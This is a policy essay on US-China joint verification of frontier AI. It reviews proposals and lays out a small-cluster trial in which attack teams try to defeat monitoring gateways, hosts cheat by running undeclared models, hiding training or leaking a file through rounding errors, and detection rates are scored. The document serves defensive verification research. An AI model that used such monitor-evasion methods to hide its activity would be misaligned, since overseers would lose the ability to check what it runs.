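*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly and compare ways of evaluating models. Xiao also wants meetings in third countries, where researchers could disagree openly without fearing that attendance would make later travel difficult. Both scholars work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Xiao acknowledges that the Chinese government has not published an agenda for the dialogue. Their articles are good evidence that Chinese specialists can argue for joint design in public, but not that the government would let a foreign device near a Chinese data centre.

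### Whether to talk or build first

Some analysts would start with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that AI arms control is unpromising for now, because cheating is hard to detect and neither country knows how much military advantage it might be giving up. It points instead to measures like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 1987 the two governments added permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks.

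A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. Kimmel recounts that when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel also concedes that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Building equipment together can also build some confidence. Like those measures, a small technical trial is voluntary and non-binding, and engineers who work together every week will notice sooner than diplomats if the other side stops responding.

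*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. They would exchange information about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. Learning how to test for an ability can help someone build it, so Sheehan would share only methods that add much more to safety than to capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He also rules out trading Chinese safety measures for looser American chip controls, because a half-hearted concession would not make anything safer.

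Sheehan expects such talks to reveal whether the other side understands a risk, even though nobody can take its promises at face value. This is a sensible approach to precautions that a country would want anyway. It is less useful for a limit on training, because each country might want the other to obey the limit while continuing to train its own models. Officials who understand the danger may still cheat. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that his approach may not be enough. But verification equipment takes years to develop, so governments that wait until they need an agreement will not have the means to check it.

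Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of AI safety research would be least risky for rival states to share. They distinguished coordination, in which countries pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they work on them jointly. Either could advance dangerous AI in general, help the weaker country catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared infrastructure. They compared four areas of research and found that verification and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

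The finding is plausible, since a better network tap does not make anyone's model more capable. Backdoors remain a serious risk, so the partners would need to take apart copies of the equipment to look for them. The researchers compared only the risks of each area and left the benefits for later work, so a safe project might still be useless.

The most direct support for joint work comes from *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), which Chinese and Western specialists wrote together for the Safe AI Forum. The paper turns broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as three complementary approaches. Inspections and interviews would probably count as oversight, cryptographic evidence about a model's answers as proof, and monitoring devices in a data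 centre as infrastructure. A country could use one approach to cover gaps in another. For example, cryptographic evidence that a declared model produced certain answers would not reveal an undeclared second cluster.

Shih and colleagues also consider how to conduct research that both countries can trust, but they do not claim to have an arrangement ready for use. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding acceptable ones will take more research and testing, as well as contact with governments and industry. Twelve authors from rival countries and their partners were at least able to agree on what needs doing, though none of them can commit a government to it.

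Kimmel asked seven Americans who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety, to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. The former officials were less hopeful than the second group about nearly every topic. They gave only two, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The sample is small, and Kimmel found participants mainly through his own contacts, but the officials' interest in fixing open-source software is encouraging for any project that involves finding flaws in a published design.

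### Four projects compared

The ratings in this table are an analysis inferred from the nuclear cases, the AI prototypes and the proposals above. They are not measurements.

| Project | Usefulness | Leakage | Cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and test protocols | Needed for any later check, but no evidence about equipment | Low, if tests for dangerous abilities stay out | A few specialists and regular meetings | Easy to abandon |
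| Joint attack exercise on an open design | Finds flaws early, but says little about daily use | Moderate, because attacks reveal skills | Several copies of a device and two teams | Easy to leave, but disclosed attacks stay known |
| Joint trial on a small cluster of older chips | Measures how often the equipment is wrong | Low to moderate, with public models at a neutral site | Chips, a site and staff for about a year | The partners can switch it off and divide the equipment |
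| Joint manufacture of a monitoring device | Best evidence about the finished device | High, unless the factory is old | A production line for several years | Hard to undo once sites depend on the device |

Shared terms matter because a definition can determine whether a country is cheating. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁵ calculations. A company uses 8 × 10²⁴ for the first stage of training a model and another 4 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and error. The company is 20 per cent below the limit if only the first stage counts and 20 per cent above it if both do. The American and Soviet scientists of 1959 disagreed about their formulas only after their governments had started negotiating over the results.

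Officials may welcome this work as a modest first step. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the first talks to try to define terms such as "frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Kimmel warns that even shared words can have different meanings. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protection for users or protection against foreign threats. Diplomats could spend years on a general glossary, but to write a short list for one experiment, engineers would have to define "training" precisely enough for a machine to record it.

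In a joint attack exercise, both countries' specialists would try to defeat a published design, such as the gateway that records traffic at the edge of a data centre. They could do most of this at home with their own copies. Each team would lodge a fingerprint of its list of flaws before seeing the other's, so that neither could copy. The overlap between the lists then gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of

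12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. This estimate optimistically assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. A team could also keep its best attacks secret. If the second team held back three flaws that only it had found, the estimated total would fall to 12 × 7 / 6, or 14. The shared list would contain 13 flaws, and the partners would expect one more when about seven were missing. An exercise like this is good at showing that a design is bad, but a clean result from a rival is weak evidence that the design is sound.

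Joint manufacture is a poor first project, although it would bring the two countries closest to a device that both could use. They would have to choose a design before knowing whether it works, and then open a factory to each other while the United States is trying to keep its technology away from China. In November 2026, VOA reported, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that, among other aims, targets the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Large joint projects can also run late. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, an international fusion project whose members include rival powers, is nine years behind schedule.

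A trial on a small cluster is the best first project of the four because it is the only one that would measure how often the equipment misses cheating or wrongly flags an honest host. It should start with a short list of terms and an attack exercise. Both stages are inexpensive, and if either fails, the partners can stop before installing anything.

### A plan for the small-cluster trial

The plan below is illustrative, and its numbers are a starting point for negotiation. The trial would take place in a third country and use two clusters of 16 chips each, one with American chips and one with Chinese chips. Nvidia's H100 would be enough for the American cluster. It is older than the H200, which China can already buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both clusters would use only openly available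 models and public data.

On each cluster, the host would claim that it ran only the declared model and did no training. The monitor would check this claim with a gateway, power sensors and a few extra chips to rerun some of the work.

| Role | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Americans on one cluster, Chinese on the other | Run the declared work, or cheat when the referee orders it |
| Monitor | The other country's engineers | Operate the checking equipment and judge each session |
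| Attack teams | One from each country, with no part in building the equipment | Invent ways for their country's host to cheat |
| Referee | A laboratory in the third country | Draw up a secret schedule and keep the score |
| Officials | One named contact from each government | Approve equipment and topics, and deal with a suspected leak |

Each country would host and monitor at the same time, so neither would have to go first. Xiao points out that much of the expertise in advanced AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to act. Each delegation therefore needs both engineers and an official who can make decisions, or the trial will repeat the mismatch in Geneva.

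The work would proceed in this order.

1. Agree on terms, pass marks and which results to publish. Both governments also approve a list of forbidden subjects and clear the equipment for export, because export controls have held up joint projects before.
2. Publish the gateway design and let both attack teams work on it at home. The engineers then fix what the teams find.
3. Build a batch of gateways for each cluster and put it through the Los Alamos procedure of host certification and random selection.
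4. Install the equipment and run it for a few weeks with no cheating, so that the engineers can find the causes of false alarms.
5. Run 450 sessions of four hours on each cluster, which takes about 75 days. In 300 of them the host is honest. In the other 150 it cheats, in one of three ways, with 50 sessions for each. It runs an undeclared model, hides training among its declared work, or smuggles out a one-megabyte file.
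6. Publish the results, including the failures, and wipe or destroy every part that stored data.

The smuggling test is serious even on 16 chips. The worst-case leak through rounding errors, scaled down from an estimate for 200,000 chips, is 3,200 bits a second, enough to send out the file in about 42 minutes. Exact recomputation should prevent this, and the trial would show whether it does with real equipment.

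The trial should also measure what the monitor learns about honest work. Before each honest session, the referee tosses a coin to decide which of two sets of requests the host will run. Afterwards, the monitor uses everything its equipment recorded to guess which set the host ran.

| Measure | Pass mark for each cluster | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating detected | At least 45 of 50 sessions for each method | Equipment that really catches only 80 per cent would do this well about one time in 20 |
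| False alarms | None in 300 honest sessions | Equipment with a false alarm rate of one per cent would manage this about one time in 20 |
| Leaks to the monitor | No more than 170 correct guesses in 300 | Pure guessing would exceed this less than one time in 100 |
| Outages | An outage during a cheating session counts as a miss | A real host could choose when to have one |

Equipment that passes testing could still raise false alarms in daily use. At a site with six sessions a day, a false alarm rate of one per cent per session would produce about 22 a year. A single alarm should therefore lead to a technical review, not an accusation.

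The partners would also need to agree in advance when to stop.

- If anyone finds an undeclared transmitter or an unapproved part, the trial stops at once. The referee seals the equipment, and a joint team has two weeks to examine it.
- If the monitor misses six sessions of one kind of cheating, it can no longer reach 45 out of 50. The partners end that series and repair the design. They should treat this as a useful result, and reward the attack team that achieved it.
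- If the monitor's guesses pass the limit of 170, the host may disconnect the sensor responsible until the engineers have found the leak.
- If a stage runs more than three months late, either country may leave with its copies of the equipment and the results so far.

An unrelated crisis is harder to plan for. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. A technical agreement would not have prevented that, but it can allow both teams to go home during such a crisis while the referee keeps the site locked, and it can set a date for work to resume unless one government formally withdraws.
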